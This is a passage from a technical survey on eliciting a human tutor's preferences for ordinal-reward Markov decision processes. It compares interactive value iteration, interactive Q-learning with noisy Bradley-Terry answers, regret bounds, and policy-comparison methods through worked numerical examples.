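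These errors fade like any others, because each sweep multiplies them by at most γ. Suppose the planner's choice in sweep t falls short of the best one by at most e^−t. At γ = 0.95, all these shortfalls together can leave an error of at most 0.63γ^T after T sweeps. Starting with values of zero can leave an error of 20γ^T, so the tolerance adds only about 3% to it. (With several actions, a chain of near-ties can make this a few times larger.)

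The planner has to continue until the tolerance is below 10^−7, which happens in sweep 17. At γ = 0.95 this adds no sweeps, since the ordinary stopping rule already requires more than 130.

Postponing a question can also improve it. In the two-state example, the threshold for x is 0.75 in the second sweep. If b keeps winning, the threshold reaches about 0.801 by the fifth sweep, close to the true tie at 0.8. A planner that asks in the second sweep may therefore have to ask again, whereas one that waits until the fifth can ask about a threshold that is nearly exact.

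The tolerance e^−t is too strict to achieve this. In the second sweep, b could be 0.25 worse than a, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.14, so the planner still asks about 0.75. If the tolerance had stayed at 0.3 for the first four sweeps, the planner would have waited until the fifth to ask.

None of the three changes helps with Gilbert's later example, in which the original algorithm asked seven questions although one would have been enough. Each sweep leaves only one pair open, so there is nothing to wait for or reorder. The gap between thresholds also shrinks by a factor of 3 per sweep, while the tolerance shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7), and the gap stays larger than the tolerance until the twelfth sweep. Because the modified planner can't stop before sweep 17, the tutor would have to answer more than seven questions.

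### How many questions the changes saved

Gilbert and colleagues added the changes one at a time, on the same problems as in the previous section, and averaged the number of queries over 20 runs. The figures for the random MDPs are approximate.

| Version | Sharing resources between servers | COACH, prompts for people with dementia | Random MDPs, 100 states | Random MDPs, 300 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
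| Original algorithm | 188.65 | 169.85 | 80 | 120 |
| Delayed questions | 108.9 | 114.7 | 60 | 85 |
| ... and the most informative first | 86.9 | 77.85 | 45 | 55 |
| ... and early errors tolerated | 66.3 | 71.2 | – | 40 |

Delaying questions saved the most in the two applied problems. It is also the simplest change and introduces no approximation. The last row understates the benefit of tolerating early errors, because the other changes had already removed many of the questions it could have saved. In the random MDPs, delaying questions and tolerating early errors, without prioritising the questions, required fewer of them than delaying and prioritising did. Gilbert and colleagues found this surprising.

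At half a minute per question, a session on the server problem would take 33 minutes instead of more than an hour and a half. The 66 comparisons are far fewer than the 200 or so bound queries that Regan and Boutilier needed in their 2009 paper for a server problem of the same size. The dementia problem took 71 comparisons, more than the 60 or so bound queries that Regan and Boutilier needed in their 2011 paper on online optimisation. On that problem, their planner started with a reward expressed as a sum of separate parts, with 12 parameters and initial limits on each, whereas value iteration started with only the order of the reward levels.

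As with the original algorithm, the number of questions depended much more on the number of reward levels than on the number of states, especially once the planner used all three changes. Extra states add comparisons but no new unknowns, so earlier answers settle many of the added comparisons. When extra states do add questions, it is mainly because some pair of actions is more likely to be nearly tied, and separating them requires more precise reward values.

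Each additional reward level adds an unknown. With three levels there is one unknown, and three questions that each halve its range reduce it to an eighth. With ten levels there are eight unknowns, and reducing the range of each to an eighth means shrinking the volume of C by a factor of 8^8. That takes 24 questions even if each one halves C. A designer who wants to ask the tutor fewer questions should therefore try to merge reward levels before simplifying the states.

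As before, a program played the tutor in all these tests, and it never hesitated, got tired or made a mistake.

### Finding the candidate policies before asking

The planner could also wait for several sweeps before querying the tutor. When Gilbert and colleagues let it wait three sweeps at a time in a preliminary test, it needed only about 25 queries for random MDPs with 50 states, 5 actions and 10 reward levels. But they warn that the number of vectors to keep for each state can easily become very large.

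In those MDPs, each action can lead to five different states, so the number of vectors can grow quickly with each sweep. The first sweep leaves one vector per state, because the order of the rewards is enough to rank single rewards. The second can leave five, one for each action. In the third, the planner has to combine each action with every possible choice of vector for the five next states, which gives 5 × 5^5 = 15,625 combinations per state. A fourth sweep could give 5^31, or more than 10^21. Filtering removes many of these vectors, but the planner has to avoid generating most of them.

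Alizadeh and colleagues take waiting to its limit. Their planner approximates the whole set of nondominated policies, meaning those that are optimal for at least one admissible reward function, before it asks the tutor anything. (In another paper from the same year, *Advantage Based Value Iteration For Markov Decision Processes With Unknown Rewards* (2016), the planner still asked its questions during value iteration.)

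In the two-state example, there are only two such policies, with count vectors 1.6 r3 + 0.4 r1 and 2 r2. The planner therefore needs to ask the tutor only one question, a choice between these two, while interactive value iteration needed up to two questions. Selecting questions by S-score would not have led to this one, because it splits the range of x into 80% and 20%, less evenly than the question at 0.75. An even split gives the most information about the rewards, but the planner doesn't always need that information to choose a policy.

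Alizadeh and colleagues' planner builds its list by first finding the best policy for each kind of reward by itself. For every policy on the list, it then calculates how the vector of reward totals would shift if the policy took a different action in one state. With 128 states and 5 actions, there are 640 such shifts, too many to try in every combination, so the planner groups shifts that point in similar directions and makes all the changes in a group at once. It keeps the new vector only if that vector lies outside the convex hull of the list (the smallest convex region containing all of its vectors) and isn't too close to a vector already there. A vector inside the hull can't be better than every vector on the list, whatever the rewards are. The list is finished when the hull stops growing.

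The planner questions the tutor only after this. It draws 1,000 random reward functions, asks the tutor to compare the pair of vectors that splits these functions most evenly, and removes the vector she rejects. It repeats this until no unresolved pairs are left.

The tests had the same setup as Alizadeh and colleagues' runs in the previous section, in which the planner didn't know the order of the rewards. The table gives the results for the finer of two precision settings. The highest possible value was 20.

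| Entries in each reward vector | Policies on the list | Questions, list first | Questions, interactive value iteration | Value lost, list first | Value lost, interactive value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 154.4 | 16.0 | 42.2 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 32.2 | 15.7 | 67.8 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Making the list first reduced the number of questions by 62% to 86%, and the policies were almost as good. The drop from 154 policies to 32 in the last row is suspicious, because more unknown rewards should produce more candidates. The planner probably missed many of them.

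Reducing the number of questions required much more computation. Building the list took about a minute with two entries, 52 minutes with three and 15 minutes with four. With three entries, the coarser setting reduced the time to under three minutes and the number of questions to 12, but the loss in value rose to 0.34.

Alizadeh and colleagues point out that the planner can reuse the list for every user, because it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. With two entries, this makes up for the initial computing time after seven users. With three or four, it never does, because choosing the questions takes longer than a complete run of interactive value iteration (229 seconds against 7 with three entries). But a tutor's time is usually worth more than a computer's. If she takes half a minute per question, a session, including the time spent waiting for the computer, lasts 12 minutes instead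 of 21 with three entries, and about 9 minutes instead of 34 with four.

These problems had at most three unknown rewards. Regan and Boutilier had already found more than 6,000 nondominated policies in problems with eight reward parameters, and the number grows exponentially in the worst case. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) gives an example in which a planner makes a series of yes-or-no choices, and each yes adds one unit of a different outcome that the user may like or dislike. With 20 choices, there are roughly one million combinations, and each is the only best one for some user.

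Yet 20 easy questions ("do you like this outcome?") would be enough to find the right combination. So a long list may not require many questions, as long as the planner can find good ones without writing the list out.

Yang's own solution is to keep a menu of first actions instead of a list of policies. The menu only has to include a first action that starts an optimal plan for each possible user, and the planner works out the rest once it knows the user's preferences. In an example with four departure bays at a logistics terminal, keeping two is enough. But even checking that a menu is complete is intractable in the worst case.

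### Fewer questions or easier ones

Counting questions makes sense only if they are about equally hard, and postponing them tends to make them harder. In the two-state example, the planner asks in the second sweep whether the tutor prefers three best rewards and one worst to four middle ones. By the fifth sweep, the exact question is whether she prefers 205 best rewards and 51 worst to 256 middle ones. The planner can round this to four best and one worst against five middle ones in this example, but rounding works less well with many reward levels. If the planner makes the whole list first, every question covers the entire future.

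With three entries, the tutor in Alizadeh and colleagues' study answered 16 questions instead of 42. Even if the questions are harder, she saves time as long as each one takes her less than 2.6 times as long. With four entries, the limit is 4.3 times. Nobody has measured how much longer people take to compare long futures than short ones.

For other kinds of question, *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) found that setting numerical limits with sliders took people about three times as long as choosing between two options, and a full ranking took about four times as long. *Beyond Labels* (2026) estimates how many seconds a person needs for each type of question and picks the one that provides the most information per second. The same rule would suit interactive value iteration, which could then prefer a short question to a slightly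 more informative long one.

A question can also be hard because the options are too similar. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast it should reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is possible, the question that best halves the range is whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but hardly anyone could tell the difference. The S-score has the same weakness, because it counts the reward functions on each side of the plane without measuring their distance from it.

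Bıyık and colleagues instead maximise the expected information gain, which is the planner's uncertainty about the answer minus the user's own uncertainty in giving it. If the user never hesitates, the second part is zero and only the split between the possible answers matters. An even split then provides one bit of information and a split of 75% to 25% provides 0.81, so the ranking is the same as with the S-score. If the user hesitates between similar options, questions that compare them lose most of their value. In simulations, the robot learned faster with this rule than with one that only tried to rule out as many reward functions as possible. People who tried both on a real robot found the first rule's questions easier.

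They also give each question a cost and prove that the robot should stop as soon as no question is worth its cost. This rule could spare the tutor some questions, but a question's value here is the information it gives about the rewards. A planner could therefore keep asking about rewards that no longer affect its choice of policy. Using minimax regret would prevent this.

People can manage a short session of comparisons. In a user study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) limited each session to ten comparisons, and participants rated the overall workload as lower than that of guiding a robot through the task by hand. After ten answers, the learned behaviour was considerably better if the system had started with prior assumptions about the reward, and explanations improved it further. Prior knowledge, such as the order of the reward levels, can therefore also reduce the number of questions.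 However, the improved algorithm still needed far more than ten comparisons in its two applied problems (66 or 71).

In a long session, the later answers may also be worse than the early ones. *QUIVER* (2026) chooses between types of question according to their cost. It treats that cost as fixed, but notes among its limitations that tired people may answer more slowly and less consistently. If so, cutting a session from 189 questions to 66 would save an hour of the tutor's time and also make her less likely to give the planner a wrong answer.

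## A tutor who makes mistakes

Asking fewer questions gives the tutor fewer chances to make a mistake, but in interactive value iteration a single mistake is enough to remove her true rewards from the admissible reward set C. This happens with the careless tutor from the earlier example, whose middle reward x is 0.85 but whose answer limits x to at most 0.75.

If the planner next asks whether x is at least 0.5, she truthfully says yes, and C shrinks to the range from 0.5 to 0.75. The two answers are consistent, so they don't reveal the mistake. If it instead asks whether she prefers five middle rewards or four best and one worst, she truthfully picks the five middle ones, which requires x to be at least 0.8. Her earlier answer limited x to at most 0.75, so C is empty, and the linear programs that compare count vectors have no solution.

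Interactive value iteration would have skipped the question about five middle rewards, but a planner that asked the tutor both questions at once, or repeated some questions as a check, could find no reward function that fits all her answers. The contradiction would show that she had made a mistake, but not which answer was wrong.

At a 2013 workshop in Prague, Weng and colleagues presented interactive Q-learning, a method more tolerant of the tutor's mistakes. It treats each answer as evidence about the rewards, so later answers can outweigh a mistaken one. It also learns from experience, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities.

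### Counting rewards from experience

Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each state s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes a now and acts as well as it can afterwards. It tries an action, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just seen:

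Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The update contains no transition probabilities. Likely next states occur more often, so they influence the estimate more. But the agent needs an environment or simulator in which it can try actions many times.

With ordinal rewards, Q(s, a) becomes a count vector and r becomes the unit vector e(s, a) for the level received. The agent can't take a maximum over vectors, so it stores the action B(s) that it currently considers best in each state:

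Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ e(s, a) + γ Q(s′, B(s′)) − Q(s, a) ]

In the two-state example with γ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the agent's estimate for b in state 1 is (0.3, 0, 1.5), with the levels listed from worst to best. The agent takes b, receives the best reward and lands in state 2, where its estimate is (1.2, 0, 0.8). The total estimated from this one experience is (0, 0, 1) + 0.5 × (1.2, 0, 0.8) = (0.6, 0, 1.4), so the agent moves its estimate for b in state 1 a tenth of the way there, to (0.33, 0, 1.49).

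The agent then checks whether B(s) is still the best action in s. If it has just tried a different action, it compares that action with B(s). If it has just tried B(s), the new estimate may be worse than the old one, so it compares B(s) with all the alternatives.

### A tutor who is usually right

Weng and colleagues describe the tutor's answers with the Bradley-Terry model, which makes mistakes more likely when the options are close in value. Let D be the value of N minus the value of N′ under her true rewards. The probability that she chooses N is

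P(N ≻ N′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−cD))

The number c is her precision. If c is 0, she answers at random, and as c grows, her answers approach those of a tutor who never errs.

With x = 0.85, five middle rewards are worth 4.25, while four best rewards and one worst are worth 4, so D is 0.25. If the tutor's precision c is 4, she correctly chooses the middle rewards with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, and makes a mistake 27% of the time. On the question she got wrong, which compared four middle rewards with three best and one worst, D is 3.4 − 3 = 0.4 and she is right 83% of the time. If c were 10, she would be right 92% of the time on the first question and 98% on the second.

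The agent estimates the rewards from the tutor's answers by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make all her answers together as probable as possible. With c = 4 and the best reward fixed at 1, the two contradictory answers that emptied C now give a compromise estimate of about 0.79 for x. If the agent repeats the question she got wrong and she answers correctly this time, the estimate rises to about 0.82. That is above 0.8, so the agent correctly prefers a.

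Her answers don't determine c and the size of the rewards separately, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling c. Weng and colleagues therefore hold c constant, fit the rewards, and rescale them afterwards so that the best is worth 1. At the start of a session there may be no best fit, because if some reward values fit all the answers so far, multiplying them by a larger number always makes those answers more probable. A limit on the size of the rewards would solve this.

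### Asking only when the model is unsure

The agent uses its fitted model in place of the tutor whenever it trusts the model's prediction. It decides when to trust the model using the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Given n answers, the agent draws n of them at random with replacement and fits the rewards again. It repeats this many times to get a range of fitted values for each reward level, then cuts off the extremes to get a confidence interval.

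With the two contradictory answers, a quarter of the resamples contain only the wrong answer, a quarter contain only the right one, and half contain both. The fitted values of x therefore vary widely, as they should after a contradiction.

To compare two count vectors, the agent lets each reward vary within its interval and finds the lowest and highest probability that the tutor would choose the first vector. If both probabilities are above one half, it takes the first vector, and if both are below, it takes the second. Otherwise it asks the tutor, adds her answer to the data and refits the model.

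Suppose the interval for x is 0.77 to 0.84 and c is 4. The probability that the tutor prefers four middle rewards to three best and one worst is between 0.58 and 0.81, so the agent doesn't ask. The probability that she prefers five middle rewards to four best and one worst is between 0.35 and 0.69, so the agent asks.

Under the published rule, the agent would never ask again after the first answer, because every resample of a single answer is identical and so the intervals have no width. The agent in the simulations kept asking, so the program must have handled this case, perhaps by collecting a minimum number of answers first.

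The rule can also make the agent ask unnecessary questions, because it varies each reward separately. Suppose r3 is exactly 0.2 above r2 in every refitted model, and the intervals are 0.3 to 0.6 for r2 and 0.5 to 0.8 for r3. Under every model, ten r3 and one worst reward are better than ten r2 and one best. But the agent also considers r2 = 0.6 together with r3 = 0.5, a combination found in none of the models, so it asks the tutor. It could avoid this by comparing the two vectors under each refitted model.

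### What the simulations measured

Weng and colleagues tested the method on random MDPs with 5 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and true rewards between 0 and 99. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and they averaged the results over 20 runs.

The model made roughly 80% or more of the comparisons by itself and sent the rest to the tutor. With 100 states, the tutor's share rose with the number of reward levels and was between roughly 8% and 20% for scales of 5 to 25 levels. With 20 levels, it rose slightly with the number of states and was between roughly 10% and 16% for 100 to 500 states.

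The agent makes at least one comparison per step, so even these small shares amount to many questions. For example, 8% of 100,000 comparisons is 8,000 questions, which would take the tutor 67 hours at half a minute each. Interactive value iteration needed about 80 questions for random MDPs with 100 states and 10 levels, but it knew the transition probabilities and had a tutor who never erred. Weng and colleagues didn't try to choose informative questions, but suggest doing so as future work.

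To see whether relying on the model hurt the results, they compared the method with ordinary Q-learning on the true rewards. The average loss in estimated value was below 1% of the largest single reward for every number of states tested. A policy can earn up to 20 times that reward at γ = 0.95, so the loss was less than 0.05% of the highest possible value.

This is good evidence that the fitted model could replace the tutor in most comparisons without changing the value estimates much. It doesn't show that the policies were near-optimal, because ordinary Q-learning may not have found a good policy either. With 500 states and 5 actions, 100,000 steps average only 40 updates per state-action pair. The loss formula also compares estimated values instead of running the policies. In each state, it uses the action with the highest estimate under the true rewards, even if the agent's learned policy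 chose a different one.

We learn even less about mistakes from the simulations. Weng and colleagues report neither the precision c of the simulated tutor nor how often she answered wrongly. They also treat an agent that always asks the tutor as equivalent to Q-learning with the true rewards, which is correct only if she never makes a mistake. So we can't tell whether the tutor was wrong 1% or 30% of the time when the loss stayed below 1%.

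### Errors that the model doesn't expect

People plausibly make more mistakes when the options are close, and these mistakes do little harm. If x is 0.81, for example, choosing b instead of a loses only 0.02. Predicting close comparisons correctly takes many more queries, though. In a simulation from *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization (2026)*, the best questioning method needed 413 queries to predict 90% of a balanced set of test comparisons correctly, but only about 50 when the test left out the closest pairs.

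The exact form of the model is harder to believe, because the error rate depends on the absolute difference in value. If the question about five middle rewards is multiplied by ten, the tutor chooses between 50 middle rewards and a mix of 40 best and 10 worst. D rises from 0.25 to 2.5, and with c = 4 her chance of a mistake falls from 27% to about 1 in 22,000. Larger numbers in a question wouldn't make anyone that reliable. A planner that scales up fractional counts to make them readable would therefore have to adjust c to the size of the question, or it would treat the answers as far more reliable than they are.

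A single precision for all questions is also a strong assumption. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)* shows that halving the precision turns a tutor who is right 90% of the time on a question into one who is right 75% of the time. A doctor's precision could easily fall by that much during a session as she tires. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning (2026)* gives each question its own precision, which depends on how much attention the person pays, and adds a tendency to favour one answer by default. If the precision for a question is zero, the person's answer carries no information about which option is better. *Asking Smarter Questions* sets a separate precision for each feature of the options, so the model can represent someone who ignored a feature.

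Occasional slips do more damage than the model allows for. Suppose x is 0.85 and the tutor has to choose between 20 middle rewards, worth 17 in total, and a mix of 12 best and 8 worst rewards, worth 12. With c = 4, the model gives a wrong answer a probability of about 1 in 500 million. If she presses the wrong button, the fitted rewards will move a long way to make her answer less improbable. They would barely move if the model allowed a 5% chance of a slip on every question. Researchers who simulate tutors now often include such errors. *To Go Far, Go Together (2026)*, for example, combines random choice with outright mistakes, skipped questions, ties and a myopia that makes some steps count more than others.

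The most important assumption is that the tutor's errors are independent, because then more answers average them out. A tutor who is right 73% of the time on a question needs to answer it 11 times for the majority to be right 95% of the time. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization (2026)* shows that averaging also works on a much larger scale in simulation. Bradley-Terry noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons, but learning followed the same overall trend as without noise, with a slightly looser fit.

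But a doctor who sees the same question 11 times will remember what she said. She may also make the same mistake each time for the same reason. Suppose x is 0.7, so that b is optimal, but she is in a hurry and rejects any list that contains a critical week. She will choose five middle rewards over four best and one worst every time, and the model will become more and more certain that x is above 0.8. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality (2026)* makes the same criticism of a fixed precision, which treats every departure from the true rewards as random noise. It proposes lowering the precision for comparisons in which bias is likely, so that they influence the fitted rewards less. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

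### Guarantees when the dynamics are unknown too

Weng and colleagues gave no proof that interactive Q-learning finds a good policy. Later work on related methods does give proofs, usually by putting an upper bound on cumulative regret, the total value lost over all episodes of learning. If this total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average loss per episode goes to zero.

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, prove this for an agent that initially knows neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities. In each episode, the agent runs two policies from the same state and learns only which trajectory the tutor prefers, and the tutor's answers contain Bradley-Terry noise. The agent fits the rewards by maximum likelihood with a penalty on large values, then adds random noise to the fitted rewards so that it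 also tries trajectories it knows little about. The proof assumes that rewards and transitions vary smoothly between similar states and actions, with smoothness defined by a function called a kernel.

The guarantee is very general, but the rate it gives can be slow and depends on a smoothness parameter β, which is above 1. Over K episodes, the regret grows at most in proportion to K^0.92 when β is 2, and K^0.78 when β is 4. Halving the guaranteed average loss takes about 4,100 times as many episodes in the first case and 22 times as many in the second. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible.

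*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves a stronger result that covers ordinal reward MDPs. It studies discounted MDPs in which the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. If each feature marks one reward level, the discounted feature totals are count vectors and d is the number of levels. The agent again learns from trajectory comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise. After T comparisons, with high probability, the loss of its final policy is at most proportional to √(κd³/T), up to logarithmic factors. Halving this bound therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, but it does need a subroutine that can find a near-optimal policy for any reward function it proposes. Such subroutines exist for finite MDPs.

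The constant κ is large when the Bradley-Terry curve is nearly flat somewhere. If one trajectory is far better than another, the tutor almost always says so, and her answer gives little information about how much better it is. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) gives κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H) for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. That is about 150 for 5 steps and 22,000 for 10, so a planner can use these guarantees to see how the loss shrinks but not to estimate how many questions to expect. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential growth by regularly switching to a better option for new ones to be compared with, which keeps the comparisons close. This result covers single responses to a prompt, not general MDPs.

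Wu and Sun also prove a guarantee for an agent that asks the tutor only when it is unsure. The agent draws pairs of plausible reward functions at random and asks only if they disagree enough about the difference in reward between two trajectories. This resembles the bootstrap rule, but it compares whole reward functions, so it avoids impossible combinations of rewards. A stricter threshold reduces the number of questions but increases the regret. Ignoring other factors, over 10,000 episodes the agent could ask 10,000 questions with a regret of 100, or 100 questions with a regret of 1,000. No algorithm can improve on how this trade-off depends on the number of episodes. But the ignored factors can't be neglected in practice, because the limit on questions contains d⁴. For a finite MDP, d is the number of state-action pairs, so 100 states and 5 actions give a factor of more than 60 billion.

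An agent with ordinal rewards sees a reward level at every step, which is an advantage over the agents in most of this work. Pavlovic and colleagues' agent has to use one answer about a whole trajectory to work out which steps made it good. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning (2025)* proves that the gap between learning from whole trajectories and learning from feedback on each step can be exponential.

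None of these guarantees covers the hurried doctor, because they all rely on a correct noise model. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, relax that assumption by letting each answer's probability differ from the ideal model's, as long as the differences total at most ω over K episodes. Regret here means the lost probability of beating a fixed reference policy, summed over the episodes, so it can't exceed K.

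Suppose there are 10,000 episodes and the tutor's answer probabilities are off by half a percentage point on average, so ω is 50. An agent that ignores the bias can have regret on the order of ω√K, or 5,000. Shi and colleagues' agent gives less weight to comparisons it is uncertain about. If it knows the transition probabilities, its regret is on the order of √K + ω, or 150. Learning the probabilities adds another term that grows with √K. The agent also needs an upper limit on ω in advance, which a planner would have to guess.

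Asking M tutors about each pair reduces the first term to √(K/M) but leaves ω unchanged, because tutors can share a bias. If every answer is off by a fixed amount, ω grows in proportion to K, and no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss goes to zero. So it would not help to ask the hurried doctor more questions, or to ask colleagues with the same habit.

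## Asking the tutor to compare whole policies

When a doctor judges a single week or a short list of rewards, she has to ignore what comes after it. She doesn't have to do this when she compares two complete treatment plans, because nothing comes after them. Regan and Boutilier noted in 2009 that comparing whole policies therefore avoids confusing reward with value, though they expected it to be cognitively demanding.

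In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) prove that a planner needs few comparisons between policies. They propose describing each policy by a handful of trajectories. Their method learns how much a user cares about each of several objectives. With a small change of variables, it can also learn the values of ordered reward levels.

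### Reward levels as objectives

In a multi-objective MDP, each step yields a vector of rewards, one for each objective. For example, a driver might care about saving time and about scenery. If her overall reward is a weighted sum of the two, only the weights are unknown to the planner.

Weng showed in 2017 that an ordinal reward MDP is a problem of this kind. The objectives are the counts Gi from the dominance test, where Gi counts the rewards at level i or above, and their weights are the differences ui − ui−1 between neighbouring levels. One count vector therefore dominates another exactly when it is at least as good on every objective, which is Pareto dominance.

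If critical, stable and well weeks are worth 0, x and 1, the two objectives are the number of weeks that are stable or better, with weight x, and the number of well weeks, with weight 1 − x. The steady course scores (2, 0) on these objectives and the up-and-down course scores (1.5, 1). Their weighted sums are 2x and 1 + 0.5x, the same values as before.

Weng also uses the link to make minimax regret easier to compute. Before the tutor answers any questions, the weights can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and a policy's regret is largest when all the weight is on one objective. The planner can therefore find the best score on each objective separately, then choose the policy whose largest shortfall from these scores is smallest. In the two-state example, the best scores are 2 (from a) and 1.6 (from b). Following a with probability 0.2 falls short by 0.32 on both objectives, which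 is the minimax regret found earlier. This method requires solving one ordinary MDP per objective and a linear program, instead of a series of mixed-integer programs. It no longer works once the tutor's answers rule out putting all the weight on some of the objectives.

This setting doesn't fully match that of Shao and colleagues, who add up rewards over a fixed number of steps without discounting and assume that the agent can "do nothing" and score zero on every objective. With ordinal rewards, scoring zero on every objective would mean receiving the worst level at every step, and there may be no policy that does this. Neither policy in the two-state example does, so the planner would have to ask the tutor about an imaginary option.

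### Why comparing single trajectories is not enough

Shao and colleagues assume that the planner knows the MDP, which runs for H steps and gives a reward between 0 and 1 for each of k objectives at every step. The user has hidden nonnegative weights w1, ..., wk. She values a policy at w1V1 + ... + wkVk, where Vi is the policy's expected total reward for objective i. When she compares two policies, she names the better one if their values differ by more than ε, and otherwise answers "indistinguishable". The planner doesn't know ε, which measures how finely she can tell policies apart.

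The tutor compares whole policies because her preferences between single trajectories may not determine which policy is better. Suppose one policy leads with equal probability to a good trajectory worth 10 or a bad one worth 0, while another always leads to a mediocre one. Whether the mediocre trajectory is worth 4 or 6, she prefers good to mediocre and mediocre to bad. But the first policy is worth 5 on average, so it is better than the second if the mediocre trajectory is worth 4, and worse if that trajectory is worth 6.

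This argument is weaker when the planner has many trajectories to choose from. The tutor could compare a trajectory that earns five middle rewards with one that earns four best rewards and one worst, and the choice would also reveal how far apart the reward levels are. If the tutor's mistakes follow a Bradley-Terry model, their frequency gives more evidence about these distances.

### Finding the weights

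Suppose a driver can take the motorway, a coast road or a hill road. Her weights are 1 for time saved and 1.5 for scenery, and ε is 0.2. The planner has everything in this table except the last column.

| Policy | Time saved | Scenery | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 2 | 13 |
| Coast road | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Hill road | 7 | 6 | 16 |

The planner first finds a benchmark policy. It computes the best policy for each objective separately, here the motorway and the coast road, and asks the tutor to compare them. She prefers the coast road, so that becomes the benchmark. With k objectives, this takes k − 1 comparisons.

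The benchmark is worth at least 1/(2k) of the best policy's value, provided that ε is no larger than that amount. The best policy's value is a sum of k parts, one per objective, so at least one part makes up 1/k of the total or more. The policy that is best for that objective earns at least that much from it. Allowing for the tutor's imprecision lowers the bound from 1/k to 1/(2k).

Next, the planner adds policies to its set until it can write every policy's value vector as a combination of the vectors in the set. To find each one, it searches directions at right angles to the vectors it already has and picks the policy whose vector extends furthest in one of them. It does this without asking the user any questions. It also avoids nearly parallel vectors where it can, because they would magnify small errors in the user's answers. In the example, the motorway completes the set.

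The best policies for the separate objectives don't always form such a basis. In an example from Shao and colleagues with three objectives, these policies have the vectors (8, 4, 2), (7.08, 4.17, 2.92) and (1, 2, 3). The second is 5/6 of the first plus 5/12 of the third, so the three vectors span only two dimensions. A fourth policy, with the vector (1, 3, 2), adds the missing dimension, although it isn't the best for any objective.

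The driver has said that the coast road is better than the motorway, but not by how much. To find out, the planner mixes the coast road with the "do nothing" policy, which here means staying at home. Taking the coast road with probability p and otherwise staying at home is worth 14p. The planner adjusts p until the driver can't say whether this mixture or the motorway is better.

| p | Value of the diluted coast road | Value of the motorway | Her answer |
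|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 13 | motorway |
| 0.75 | 10.5 | 13 | motorway |
| 0.875 | 12.25 | 13 | motorway |
| 0.9375 | 13.125 | 13 | indistinguishable |

The planner concludes that the motorway is worth 0.9375 times as much as the coast road (the true ratio is about 0.929). If a policy might be better than the benchmark, the planner dilutes that policy instead. The published search starts at a ratio of 2k, which is 4 here, so it would add three questions whose answers already follow from her first answer.

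Setting the value of the coast road to 1 now gives two equations:

2w1 + 8w2 = 1

10w1 + 2w2 = 0.9375

The solution gives time a weight of about 0.072 and scenery about 0.107, a ratio of 1.48, close to the true 1.5. With these weights the hill road is worth 1.15, more than either of the others, so the planner finds her best policy without having shown it to her.

She answered five questions, but three would have been enough. The hill road is best whenever scenery counts between 0.75 and 2.5 times as much as time, and her first three answers had already narrowed the ratio to between 1.33 and 2.13. The algorithm continued because it is designed to learn the weights accurately and doesn't check the minimax regret.

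### How many comparisons, and how good a policy

Shao and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at most a constant times k log(k/ε) comparisons, which grows only slightly faster than k. With ε at 0.01, going from 5 objectives to 10 multiplies this bound by 2.2. Halving ε adds about one comparison per ratio, and the number of states and actions makes no difference. There is little room for improvement, since *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* proves that learning d weights to within ε takes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons.

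The tutor may still have to answer more questions than in interactive value iteration. Ten reward levels become nine objectives, which can require eight comparisons for the benchmark and eight ratios. At ten comparisons per ratio, the total is 88. Interactive value iteration with delayed and well-chosen questions needed about 45 on random MDPs with 100 states and ten levels, although that number wasn't guaranteed in advance.

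The policy's accuracy depends on how finely the user can discriminate. If d is the number of independent directions among the value vectors, the value lost is at most

O((√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) ε^(1/3))

The proof in the appendix gives a slightly larger exponent, d + 16/3. Because of the cube root, halving the bound requires a user who notices differences one eighth as large. The first factor is a bigger problem because it grows exponentially with d, and it exceeds a billion for ten independent objectives.

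A second version of the algorithm avoids this by ignoring directions in which no policy extends further than δ = k^(5/3) ε^(1/3). Its loss is at most

O(k^(13/6) ε^(1/3))

and for ten objectives the first factor is about 150. This version needs an estimate of ε beforehand. The planner can get one by diluting the benchmark slightly and finding out when the user notices the difference.

The constants hidden in both bounds depend on the number of steps, the size of the weights and the value of the best policy, so a planner can't use the bounds to certify a particular policy. The bounds may also be too pessimistic. Shao and colleagues leave open whether the cube root is necessary, and give an example in which the estimated weights can be far off but no policy's value is wrong by more than about 2.4ε, because the errors lie in a direction in which the policies hardly differ.

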